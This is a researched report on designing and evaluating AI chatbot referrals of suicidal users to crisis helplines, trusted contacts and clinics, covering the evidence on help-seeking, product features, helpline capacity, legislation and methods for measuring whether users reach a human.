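Researchers don't fully understand why help negation happens. According to *Social comparison of mental health deliberate self injury and help negation* (2023), hopelessness, stigma, shame, worries about confidentiality and earlier experiences of help explain only part of it. A chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that a refusal is a symptom and push harder. If someone's earlier experience of help was bad, their refusal may be a sensible judgement about that service.

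Help negation also isn't universal. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a review, found that suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts were associated with more help-seeking in that age group. This may differ from Wilson and Deane's findings partly because people with more serious problems have more reason to look for help, and partly because the students in their survey reported what they intended to do, which can differ from what people actually do. A chatbot should therefore expect refusals from people at high risk, but shouldn't assume they will never accept help.

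### What gatekeeper training can and can't show

Suicide prevention programmes have long taught people to deal with this reluctance. Their gatekeeper training shows non-clinicians who meet people at risk, such as teachers, how to get them to help. The best-known version is QPR (question, persuade, refer). *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe*, a trial protocol, describes the gatekeeper asking the person about their behaviour, persuading them to seek help if there are warning signs, and referring them to treatment where appropriate. The school staff in that trial got a two-hour lecture and an hour of role play.

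Chatbots mostly skip the middle step, persuasion. Nepal and colleagues point out that persuading someone largely means understanding what is stopping them and helping them solve it. They suggest adapting the method for chatbots.

Training reliably improves gatekeepers' knowledge, but its effect on referrals is much less certain. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours* reviews three controlled trials that measured behaviour, two of which found some positive effects. In the third, about five months after training, staff who had learned QPR questioned fewer potentially suicidal students than untrained staff did, and referred fewer to mental health services. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* covers an uncontrolled study of QPR for students that found a large gain in knowledge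 but no significant increase in referrals to campus services. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports lasting gains in knowledge and confidence but only small changes in what gatekeepers said they did.

There is even less evidence that the people gatekeepers talk to then get help. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022) compared staff training, student workshops, both, and neither at 12 German schools. Trained staff had more conversations with students in need, but students who attended the workshops didn't seek help more often. In a Dutch study, *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, 12% of gatekeepers described a young person finding help, for instance from a GP or a helpline. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many would have found help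 anyway.

Teaching students directly had a similar result in a randomised trial of a Dutch school programme called HEYLiFE. *Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* reports that the odds of intending to seek professional help were about 1.5 times as high among students in the programme as in the comparison group, but that there was no detectable difference in how many received it. A chatbot developer who measured only how willing users felt to seek help after a conversation could wrongly conclude that more of them would get it.

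These trials mostly tested whether a short course changes what busy adults do months later. A trained teacher may forget the steps or never meet a suicidal student, so the weak results don't show that asking and persuading fail when someone does them. A chatbot's developer can build the steps into every relevant conversation. One trial in the school review found that training led staff to ask more students about suicide only if they were already doing so. If the method works best for people who already have these conversations, that is mildly encouraging for chatbots, because the user has already raised the subject.

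### Asking about barriers

Asking what stops someone from seeking help has more direct evidence behind it than any other wording choice. The Koko and Dutch trials of barrier-reduction messages disagreed, but both are consistent with a small benefit. A question also has an advantage over a prepared answer because people's reasons for refusing help differ so much. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* found that people were more likely to refuse help if they would hide depression from everyone, or if they wouldn't feel comfortable deciding to see a professional. The paper suggests that some of the second group may have learned from experience to see professional help as futile. Reassurance about confidentiality might help someone who is ashamed, but it wouldn't help someone who has already called and got nothing from it.

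If the chatbot asks why someone won't call, the question should be easy to decline. "Why won't you call?" can sound like an accusation, while "Is there something about calling that puts you off?" lets the person answer briefly or not at all. This advice is based on common sense and hasn't been tested. If the user says the problem isn't serious enough, which was the most common reason in the Dutch trial, the chatbot can explain that people can use a crisis line even if they aren't about to act. It shouldn't insist that they are in more danger than they say.

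### Offering a choice and explaining what will happen

One clinician told Tang and colleagues that a chatbot could ask which of two services the person might use, such as 988 or Crisis Text Line, to remind them that they have some control. Nobody has tested this, but indirect evidence supports offering different kinds of help. Koko's users named a text line far more often than a phone line. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, some people turned to a professional or a friend after talking to a chatbot in a crisis, but none reported contacting a helpline. Two or three different kinds of help, such as texting a crisis line, calling a friend or contacting a former therapist, are probably more useful than five phone numbers.

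Experts interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues suggested making the first step even smaller. A chatbot could help the user name people who might be supportive, ask whether there is someone they could go to tomorrow, or let them practise what to say. These steps don't complete a referral, but they may help someone who doesn't know how to begin.

Explaining what happens on a call can ease some fears, but only if the explanation is honest. Tang and colleagues note that US crisis lines may locate a caller and involve the police if they believe someone is in imminent danger. A chatbot that promises complete privacy could persuade someone to call and leave them feeling betrayed. It would be better to say that such interventions are uncommon, explain when they can happen, and mention that the caller can ask about them at the start of the call. The explanation also has to match the country and the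 service, because the rules differ.

### Agreeing a time and place

People often forget or put off things they intend to do. A planning prompt is meant to prevent this by asking them to decide when and where they will act. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*, tested this with employees offered free flu vaccinations at work. Everyone got a letter with the clinic details, and 33.1% of those who got only these details were vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose letter also asked them to write down a date and time. Asking for a date alone raised it by 1.5 points, which could have been chance.

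A gain of about four points is worthwhile for one extra line of text. But those employees had a free clinic at work and no reason to fear it, so the prompt only had to keep them from forgetting. It may do little for someone who thinks a therapist can't help. Planning works best for referrals that can wait, such as booking a GP appointment or calling a debt adviser when the office opens at nine. In a suicidal crisis, a plan to call tomorrow could delay urgent help.

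A chatbot could also ask later whether the person followed through. One clinician suggested to Tang and colleagues that users might act because they wouldn't want to disappoint the chatbot. That might work, but it would use the person's attachment to the chatbot to pressure them, and someone who hadn't called might lie or stop using the chatbot. Asking neutrally how it went, then helping with whatever got in the way, carries less of that risk.

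### Using the word "suicide"

Whether a referral should name suicide seems to depend on what the person has already said. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of Google adverts in Australia. The first, from the March 2022 campaign described earlier, offered support without mentioning suicide. The second ran that August and was closely matched, but used openings such as "Help for suicidal thoughts".

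| What people had searched for | Clicks on adverts that didn't mention suicide | Clicks on adverts that did |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, without mentioning suicide | 5.11% | 2.77% |
| Suicidal thoughts, stated outright | 3.50% | 4.93% |
| Help for suicidal thoughts | 6.33% | 8.85% |

Among people who had explicitly stated suicidal thoughts, the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the share of displays that led to a conversion rose significantly in that group, from 1.10% to 2.13%, though a conversion could mean only two minutes on the website.

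The two sets of adverts ran five months apart and the researchers didn't randomise them, so something else may have changed in between. But a general change would probably have moved all three groups in the same direction, and one fell while the other two rose. The fall may not be a loss, because the searches in that group included "debt", and many of the people who made them had no suicidal thoughts and no reason to click.

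This supports having a chatbot match the user's directness when it makes a referral. It can plainly offer help with suicidal thoughts to someone who has written about killing themselves. An unexplained referral to a suicide hotline may put off someone who has only mentioned debt or loneliness. If that person might also be suicidal, the chatbot can ask. Sentio University notes that asking directly about suicide in a clinical setting doesn't plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

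### A sample exchange

In this invented example, a user tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about killing themselves. The chatbot asks whether they are in danger right now, and they answer that they aren't going to do anything tonight. It says they can call or text 988, and they reply that they would rather just talk here.

The chatbot writes, "We can keep talking. Is there something about contacting them that puts you off?" The user is afraid someone will send the police. The chatbot replies, "That's an understandable worry. It's uncommon, but it can happen if they think your life is in immediate danger. You can ask them about it first. If you'd rather not contact them tonight, is there anyone you'd feel okay texting? We could write the first line together." The user mentions a sister, and they draft a message asking her to call at eight.

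In this reply, the chatbot accepts that the user wants to keep talking but doesn't offer itself as a replacement for other people. It asks why the user refused before addressing the reason, and the smaller step it suggests leads to a person the user already trusts. The referral is complete if the sister rings and the user tells her what has been going on, but not if they talk only about work.

If the user had also refused the second suggestion, the chatbot could have kept the 988 number visible, continued the conversation and raised the subject again before it ended. If the user had said at the start that they were about to act, the chatbot should have recommended emergency help immediately and left the question about barriers for later.

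## How to connect the person to a service that can answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now add helpline panels or banners to their written referrals, so users no longer have to look for a number. This is still signposting, because the user has to make contact and explain everything again. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert a friend or relative, but only if the user has set it up. Every design also depends on someone being free to answer. The US crisis line 988 answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, and Samaritans answered 69% of its UK calls in 2024.

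### Helpline panels and the directory behind them

When OpenAI's systems detect signs of distress, ChatGPT can show a short message such as "Help is available", with local helplines that the user can contact in one click. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the trigger can be something the user types or a page they open in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

Gemini's panel lets users call, text or chat with a hotline, or open its website. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after the user has seen it. A panel that stays available suits someone who refuses help at first and then reconsiders, as many Koko users did, while a temporary banner is less annoying for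 someone the software has flagged by mistake. It is unclear which leads to more calls.

All three companies have hired ThroughLine. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that the firm's network has grown to 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. ThroughLine matches each flagged user with an available service nearby, but only for certain problems, such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. Because the companies share a supplier, a mistake in its directory could appear in several chatbots at once.

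Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes conversations to helplines. This protects privacy, but someone who has spent two hours explaining their situation to a chatbot has to explain it again to a counsellor. The chatbot could offer to write a two-sentence summary that the user could edit, then text to the helpline or read aloud. The user would still decide what the counsellor learns. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to try.

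### How Trusted Contact works

The user has to start the process. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account names one other adult in the settings, giving that person's email address and preferably a phone number. ChatGPT then sends that person an invitation, which they have a week to accept. Either adult can end the arrangement later.

Automated systems then look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious risk. If they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the risk may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

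The contact learns that the user may have discussed suicide in a worrying way, but doesn't see any of the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide and suggests offering to call or text a crisis line together. A contact who does this and stays until a counsellor answers is providing something close to a warm handoff. If the contact can't reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another way or asking someone else the user trusts, and calling emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger.

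Even if the review takes less than an hour, the contact may be asleep or at work when the message arrives. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still recommends helplines to people who use the feature.

| Feature | Who makes the first contact | Kind of handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline panels in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | The user | Signposting |
| Trusted Contact | A friend or relative, after an alert | Close to direct referral, with consent given in advance |
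| Crisis buttons in Therabot, a therapy chatbot | The user | Signposting |
| Calls and texts from Therabot's staff | A staff member | Close to direct referral; a warm handoff if they stay while the user reaches further help |

### Whether people can find Trusted Contact

In September 2026, four months after the launch, the feature was hard to find. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked with her editor and several other ChatGPT users, and none had received a prompt about it. A colleague who set up a new account didn't see one either. When she asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app.

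OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers, and NPR's informal test can't show how many people have come across the feature. A suggestion made during a crisis would often come too late, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

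Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. In focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside, who heads a suicide prevention charity, people who have had suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up, because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. If she is right, the feature will mostly help users who already have someone to confide in. Asking every new user for a contact, as a doctor's surgery does, would at least mean that users don't have to find the feature themselves.

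### Staff who contact the user

Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built, has a stronger design because its staff make the first contact. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that when the software detects a high risk, a flashing button lets the user contact 988, Crisis Text Line or the emergency services. At the same time, a staff member calls or texts the user to assess the risk and, if necessary, connect them to further care. Users can ignore both and keep chatting, because Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, would rather they stayed with something they were willing to use.

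*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot. The number of interventions doesn't show how many people picked up the phone or went on to further care. The trials of direct referral in Houston and Seattle are better evidence for this design, although neither involved people in a suicidal crisis.

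The cost would be much higher for a consumer chatbot. NPR estimates that 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal intent. If staff spent 30 minutes on each user, including failed calls and notes, the work would take 675,000 hours a week. That would require 22,500 people each spending 30 hours a week on it, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year at an assumed $40 an hour. By comparison, the US government awarded the organisation that runs the 988 network $635.7 million over five years, or about $127 million a year.

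Calling only the 10% of users at greatest risk would cut the cost to about $140 million a year, if the software could identify them reliably. Therabot sometimes flagged people who mentioned death but had no intention of acting. A company could also call only users who accept the offer of a call, which would solve the problem of consent as well. Human review before each call would reduce false alarms but add delay.

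Some users already have a professional who could call a service for them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, most users of a mental health chatbot who screened positive for suicide risk said they were already receiving psychiatric care. All the participants had jobs and health insurance, so being in care may be less common among chatbot users in general. A chatbot can ask whether someone has a therapist and offer to help them write to that person.

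### Whether anyone answers

The most detailed figures on 988 come from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Waits are short and stable for calls but not for texts and chats.

| Service | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 988 calls | About 90% in September 2025 | 31 to 39 seconds |
| 988 texts | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
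| 988 chats | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| 988 calls in Spanish | About 84% in September 2025 | 28 seconds to 1 minute 27 seconds |
| Samaritans calls, UK | 69% in 2024 | The charity's goal is five minutes at most |

The waits for 988 are the lowest and highest monthly averages between July 2022 and September 2025. The answer rates leave out anyone who hung up before choosing a menu option. Some people who choose an option but don't get an answer have changed their minds rather than lost patience. A chatbot company therefore can't assume that 90% of the users who press its call button will get through.

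Whether a local counsellor answers also depends on where the person lives. In September 2025, local centres answered between 57% and 100% of calls, depending on the state, and between 6% and 95% of texts in states that had a local text service. If nobody local answers a call within about two minutes or a text within about five, 988 passes the contact to a national backup centre. The person may still reach someone, but a backup counsellor knows less about local clinics, so a later referral to ongoing care may be weaker. 988 still routes texts by the phone's area code, so someone who has moved may get a counsellor in their old state. It plans to change this by April 2027.

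The 69% from Samaritans (2025) in Britain is an average over the whole day. The middle of the night is the hardest shift to fill, and Samaritans is testing whether volunteers who work from home could help. Night staffing matters for chatbot referrals because many people turn to chatbots when other help is closed.

The figures for the National Health Service's own crisis lines are older. The Justice Gap's *20% of NHS crisis lines calls go unanswered, research shows* draws on BBC figures from 29 of the 47 health trusts that ran such lines. Long waits for NHS treatment are one reason people turn to chatbots, according to Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), so a referral back to the NHS should include something they can use while they wait.

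### How a small rise in referrals can overload a service

Suppose chatbots show the 988 number to 300,000 people in the United States each week, and the share who text it rises by one percentage point. That would add 3,000 texts a week, or about 13,000 a month, to the 119,747 that 988 received in September 2025. If its counsellors could handle 5% more texts than they received that month, they could answer only about 6,000 of the extra 13,000. The other 7,000 people would wait longer or get no answer. Even a rise of half a percentage point would be enough to use up the spare capacity.

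The 300,000 and 5% figures are invented, but 988 has had this problem. GAO reports that texts and chats rose sharply in June and July 2024, mainly because of outside advertising campaigns and improvements to the service. Answer rates fell and waits got longer.

The same 13,000 people would need less staff time if they called instead of texting. A 988 call lasts about 14 minutes on average, compared with 53 minutes for a text conversation. Even if each counsellor handled two text conversations at once, texting would take about 5,700 staff hours a month and calls about 3,000. Putting the call button first would save staff time, but it could lose people who are only willing to text.

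An extra 13,000 contacts would increase 988's total volume by only about 2%. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats grew 15% in the year to March 2026. The service could probably handle another 2% with some advance notice and funding.

A small helpline at night has much less spare capacity. Samaritans' emotional support calls in Ireland last 28 minutes on average, so three volunteers can take about six an hour. If five people usually call each hour, and a chatbot shows the number to another 200 people an hour, of whom 1% call, the line gets seven calls an hour. The queue then grows until callers give up or more volunteers arrive.

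Companies can reduce this risk by introducing more prominent referrals gradually, warning helplines beforehand and helping to pay for the extra staff. When 988 began routing calls by location, its administrator estimated the effect on each state and met with officials from the states that expected the largest increases. Google has promised $30 million over three years to helplines around the world, according to Jones Bell and Richardson. That is $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the average yearly federal award to 988's administrator.

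A chatbot's panel could also show current waits and let the user choose, for example, between waiting 12 minutes to text and 35 seconds to call. People who still have to wait could write down what they want to say. Anthropic suggests completing a short safety plan from Koko that lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

### Wrong numbers, closed services and language

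Older chatbots often failed before the user could join a queue, because they gave the wrong number. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University tested 29 of them with increasingly alarming messages, and the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes providing correct emergency numbers as the biggest problem. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to the science news site Scienceline. Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, sometimes gave hotline numbers with the wrong number of digits.

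A panel that takes its numbers from a checked directory should prevent most of these mistakes, because the model no longer produces the numbers. But directories go out of date too. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. ThroughLine sells an alternative to those sites, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

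Services can also close suddenly. The separate 988 option for LGBTQ+ young people received nearly 70,000 calls, texts and chats in June 2025, then closed on 17 July because the funding had run out. Congress has since restored the money, but in March 2026 officials were still working out how to use it. A chatbot that had learned about this option from its training data could have kept recommending it for months after it closed.

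Other services are open for only part of the week. Samaritans' online chat, which the charity wants to make permanent, runs for limited hours on six days. Helplines can forward calls when they are closed. Five helplines in Ireland diverted 6,800 out-of-hours calls to Samaritans, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nearly 90% of people calling Samaritans have suffered mental health challenges*. A chatbot should check opening hours in the user's time zone and leave out any closed service that doesn't forward calls.

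988's backup centres work only in English, so they can't take over when the Spanish service is busy. Between July 2023 and September 2025, Spanish chats rose from 287 to 1,431 a month, and the share answered fell from about 99% to 76%. Over the same period, the service answered at least 97% of Spanish texts. A chatbot could therefore improve a Spanish speaker's chances of getting an answer by sending them to the text line instead of the chat.

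### Consent, minors and contacts who may be unsafe

Trusted Contact asks the user and their chosen contact to agree in advance, and ChatGPT warns the user before anyone reviews the conversation. Consent given months earlier may not match what someone wants in a crisis. The warning gives the user a chance to reach out to the contact directly, but it could also lead them to stop talking or switch to another chatbot. Taylor told Free Malaysia Today that people in distress often share things online that they are too embarrassed to tell a person.

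People under 18 can't use Trusted Contact. When a teenager shows signs of acute distress, ChatGPT's parental controls can instead alert a parent with a linked account. This will help many families, but the teenager may be afraid of that parent. A chatbot should also offer teenagers a confidential youth helpline and ask whether another adult, such as a teacher or an aunt, would be safer to talk to.

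An abusive partner could pressure a user into naming them as the trusted contact, or the user might have chosen them before the abuse began. The partner would then learn from an alert that the user may be suicidal, and could use this to control or discredit the user. Removing the partner is also risky, because OpenAI indicates that contacts can be notified when they lose the role.

OpenAI could reduce these dangers by letting users turn off alerts without telling the contact, and by privately asking users from time to time whether the contact is still the right choice. Allowing a second contact would also make it easier to stop relying on an unsafe one. ThroughLine's directory pages include a button that closes the site immediately, for users whose screens someone may be watching. The button doesn't remove the conversation from the chatbot's history, so a chatbot that detects possible abuse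 should also explain how to delete the conversation.

The same caution applies to an ordinary suggestion to talk to someone close. The chatbot can first ask, "Is there someone you'd feel safe telling?" This is better than naming a partner or parent just because the user mentioned them earlier.

### Following up after a referral

A follow-up message can help people whose first attempt failed. If a helpline answers 69% of callers, and a message leads half of the others to try again with the same chance of success, about 80% will get through. The gain for Samaritans would probably be smaller, because some of its callers already try more than once.

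Direct evidence that follow-up helps is limited. The trial of suicidal young people described earlier combined follow-up calls with a family therapy session, so it can't show how much the calls helped. Thailand's eye-screening programme didn't test its reminders separately either. A reminder makes sense for someone who might forget an appointment, but it is less clear how a message would help someone who was afraid to call in the first place.

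Many people will also ignore the message, as most Koko users did, but it can still prompt people to act even if they don't reply. The timing should suit the referral. A message after a few hours may be right for a crisis line, while a clinic appointment calls for a reminder the day before and a question afterwards.

When a chatbot follows up on a referral, how it responds to the user's answer matters more than the question it asks. Someone who got no answer needs another number or another way to make contact, and someone who had a bad call may need a different service. The chatbot should ask permission to follow up when it makes the referral, and let the user choose how. Someone the user fears could see a notification such as "Did you call the crisis line?" on a locked phone, so notifications should reveal nothing until the user opens the app.

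## How to measure whether a referral reached a human

Chatbot tests mostly score the replies, and from July 2027 California will collect counts of the crisis referrals companies issue. Neither measures whether anyone reached a human. A chatbot company and a helpline could measure this without identifying callers by giving each version of a referral its own phone number and counting the calls that counsellors answer. They would need about 16,300 people to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share who reach a counsellor. That is about 1.4% of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal intent each week, going by OpenAI's October 2025 estimate.

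### What tests and laws count now

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is an automated safety test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 profiles, 90 of which involve some suicide risk. Another model then rates the chatbot on five points, including whether it guided the user to human care. The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal and potentially harmful.

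The judge model applies the scoring guide about as consistently as clinicians do. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations from an earlier version of the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

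VERA-MH is much stricter than a check for a phone number. Clinicians rated how well the AI guided users to human care, and about half of their ratings (134 of 270) were "high potential for harm". They gave fewer than a third of those 134 because the AI failed to provide a valid 24-hour crisis service. They gave others because it ignored what might stop the user from seeking help, or didn't suggest both a professional and someone the user trusted.

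But a simulated user can't call anyone, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the scores predict what happens to real users. The test also scores only the chatbot's text, so a chatbot gets no credit for a helpline panel or for staff who phone the user, even though these may do more than the wording to connect the user with a person.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to count crisis referrals, but not to score them. Beginning on 1 July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from these reports. The first reports, if filed in 2027, will cover 2026, so companies should already be keeping count.

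A count of notifications doesn't show how many people saw one. Two companies could both report 1,000 notifications if one's chatbot referred 1,000 people once each and the other's referred 100 people ten times each. Some chatbots repeat a referral after every refusal, and the law doesn't specify whether each repetition counts. The law also allows only the listed items in the report, so a company would have to publish a completion rate separately.

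An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, according to a California Legislature analysis. Comparing that figure with the number of referrals would have shown roughly how often detection led to a referral. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation, a later bill would have required companies to report the crisis statements they detected and some of the actions they took. Neither proposal would have counted the people who reached help. The later bill had not passed by July 2026, after its author cancelled three committee hearings.

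Governor Gavin Newsom signed another Californian law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It will at least require companies that allow children to use their chatbots to test with children and parents whether they can find, understand and use the safety features. Companies must do this by January 2028 and every two years after that. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets them connect the child directly to 988 or a similar helpline instead. The law doesn't require anyone to count the children who then talk to a counsellor.

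### Six measures of follow-through

The table lists six possible measures. The first five are ordered by how close they come to proving a real exchange, starting with a tap on a screen. Self-report comes last because it can cover any stage but depends on people's memory and honesty.

| Measure | Main bias | Privacy cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a link or call button | Includes people who are only looking, and misses those who dial from another phone | Low if nobody stores who clicked | Easy, and the company can do it alone |
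| Calls or texts started | Includes people who hang up or give up in the queue | Low if thousands of people share one number | Needs a separate number or code that the helpline accepts |
| Answered contacts above a minimum length | Misses short conversations that helped | Low if the helpline shares only totals | Needs timings from the helpline's phone system |
| Arrivals reported by the service | Misses people who went elsewhere or whose arrival staff didn't record | Low for monthly totals, high for named reports | Suits clinics and advisers with appointments |
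| Linked records | Misses people who refuse consent or whose records don't match | High | Slow, and needs a legal agreement |
| Self-report | Includes mistaken or untrue answers, and many people don't reply | Moderate, because someone else may see the question | Cheap, and can count a talk with a friend |

Clicks are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread as use of a service. ResourceBot's participants, for example, often viewed information about crisis services but hardly ever used one. Privacy rules can also prevent a company from working out how many people clicked. ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* says that its public directory, Find A Helpline, records which pages and resources visitors open but removes part of each internet address and doesn't track anyone between visits. The directory can therefore show that 500 visits led to a particular helpline, but not whether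 one person made five of those visits or whether a visitor later called.

Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest using tracking technology such as cookies to get more objective data than self-report. Cookies could show that someone opened a helpline's website, but usually not that they spoke to a counsellor. They would also leave a record linking a browser to a search for crisis help. For most referrals, it is better to count contacts at the helpline.

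### Counting calls without identifying callers

A helpline can give a chatbot its own phone number, called a tagged number, which forwards calls to the usual line. If no other source gives out the number, nearly every call to it came from the chatbot's referral. Text lines can ask people to start with a code word, and a link to a web chat can carry a tag in its address. Everyone who sees the same version of a referral should share the same tag, because a different tag for each person would identify the caller.

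Tagged numbers still give an imperfect count, because someone who already knows 988 may dial it from memory, and someone else may pass the tagged number to a friend. The number also has to keep working for years, because a user may reopen an old conversation in a later crisis. Forwarding a call to 988 might lose the location information used to find a local centre, so the company and the helpline would have to test this before using tagged numbers. If they can't fix the problem, tagged text codes and chat links are safer.

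To tell a real exchange from a failed attempt, the helpline should start timing when a counsellor answers. Suppose a call counts as a success once it lasts two minutes. If timing started when the person dialled, someone who hung up after 130 seconds in the queue would count as a success rather than as someone who tried but didn't get through. For texts, the helpline could count conversations in which both sides sent at least two messages after the automatic greeting.

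Any cut-off for call length is partly arbitrary. A 90-second call is useful if the caller learns that they don't have to be suicidal to call, while a long call may never address the reason for the referral. The helpline could report results using both two-minute and five-minute cut-offs to show how much the choice matters. Counsellors would have to read the chatbot conversation to check every caller's reason against it, and the extra accuracy would be far too small a benefit to justify the loss of privacy.

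Clinics and advice services can use a similar method. In a closed-loop referral, the receiving service reports back whether the person arrived. A debt adviser could ask clients for a code from the chatbot when they book, then send the chatbot's company a monthly total of those who came. Both organisations should agree to hide very small totals, because if only one person in a small town used a code, the total could reveal who it was.

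These totals are enough to compare two versions of a referral. The company knows how many people saw each version, and the service knows how many people arrived with each code. Dividing arrivals by views gives a completion rate for each version, without either organisation sharing anyone's name. Some people will forget their code, so both rates will be too low. If about the same share forget it in each group, the better version should still have the higher rate.

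### Linking records with consent

Record linkage can follow people who reach help by another route, such as a different clinic. With the user's consent, an independent organisation would match the chatbot company's list with the service's records and return only totals. Phone numbers in both lists should be scrambled with a secret key, because without one a computer could scramble every possible number and look for matches. Neither the chatbot company's analysts nor the service's should be able to use the key on their own.

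Asking for consent makes linkage acceptable, but it can distort the result if people who are willing to share their details are also more willing to seek help. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a referral and 200 agree to linkage. Of those 200, 40 reach a service (20%), compared with 24 of the other 800 (3%). The true rate is 6.4%, but the rate in the linked records is 20%.

Linkage is impossible for anonymous services such as the Dutch helpline that Van der Burgt studied. A helpline shouldn't give up anonymity to measure the completion rate better, since some people call only because it is anonymous. Linkage makes more sense for a referral to a clinic, where patients have to give their names anyway.

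### What missing answers do to the result

For many referrals, asking the person is the only option, because no helpline's records would show that a user had talked to their sister. The question should match the definition of completion. "Did you talk or text with a person?" is better than Koko's question about trying a service, and a second question can ask whether they discussed what had been troubling them.

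The larger problem is that many people don't answer the follow-up question. When Koko tested its barrier-reduction message, 775 flagged users got the version with the extra step and 805 got only the list of services. In the first group, 325 people answered, and about 159 of them said they had tried a service. In the second group, 327 answered, and about 130 said they had. The result depends on what one assumes about the 928 people who didn't answer.

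| Assumption about people who didn't answer | With the extra step | List only | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They used services as often as those in their group who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | +9 |
| None of them used a service | 20.5% | 16.1% | +4 |
| 13% did in the extra-step group, and 20% in the list-only group | 28.1% | 28.0% | 0 |
| All did in the extra-step group, and none in the list-only group | 78.6% | 16.1% | +62 |
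| None did in the extra-step group, and all did in the list-only group | 20.5% | 75.5% | −55 |

The last two rows are not realistic, but they show that we can't even tell from the answers alone whether the message helped or did harm. The third row is more worrying because it is quite plausible. The gain disappears if, among people who didn't answer, those who got the message used services seven percentage points less often than those who didn't get it. This could happen if people who had ignored advice they had just discussed with the app felt awkward about admitting it and so didn't answer.

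Jaroszewski and colleagues also estimated the missing answers statistically from what they knew about each user, and got nearly the same result. This makes it less likely that the gain came from differences they had recorded, such as risk level, but it could still have come from something they hadn't, such as embarrassment. The same limit applies to Van der Burgt's estimates of missing outcomes for people who left the Dutch trial early.

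Counting everyone who doesn't answer as a "no" can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist, even though it can seem cautious. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups reach help. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second answer, and those who answer are typical, the measured rates will be 15% and 12%, only because more people in the first group answered.

A higher response rate narrows the range between the two extreme results, which equals the share of missing answers in one group plus the share in the other. On Koko the range was 117 points. If 90% of each group had answered, it would have been 20 points, still too wide to establish a one-point gain without further assumptions. Surveys alone are therefore a poor way to detect small improvements.

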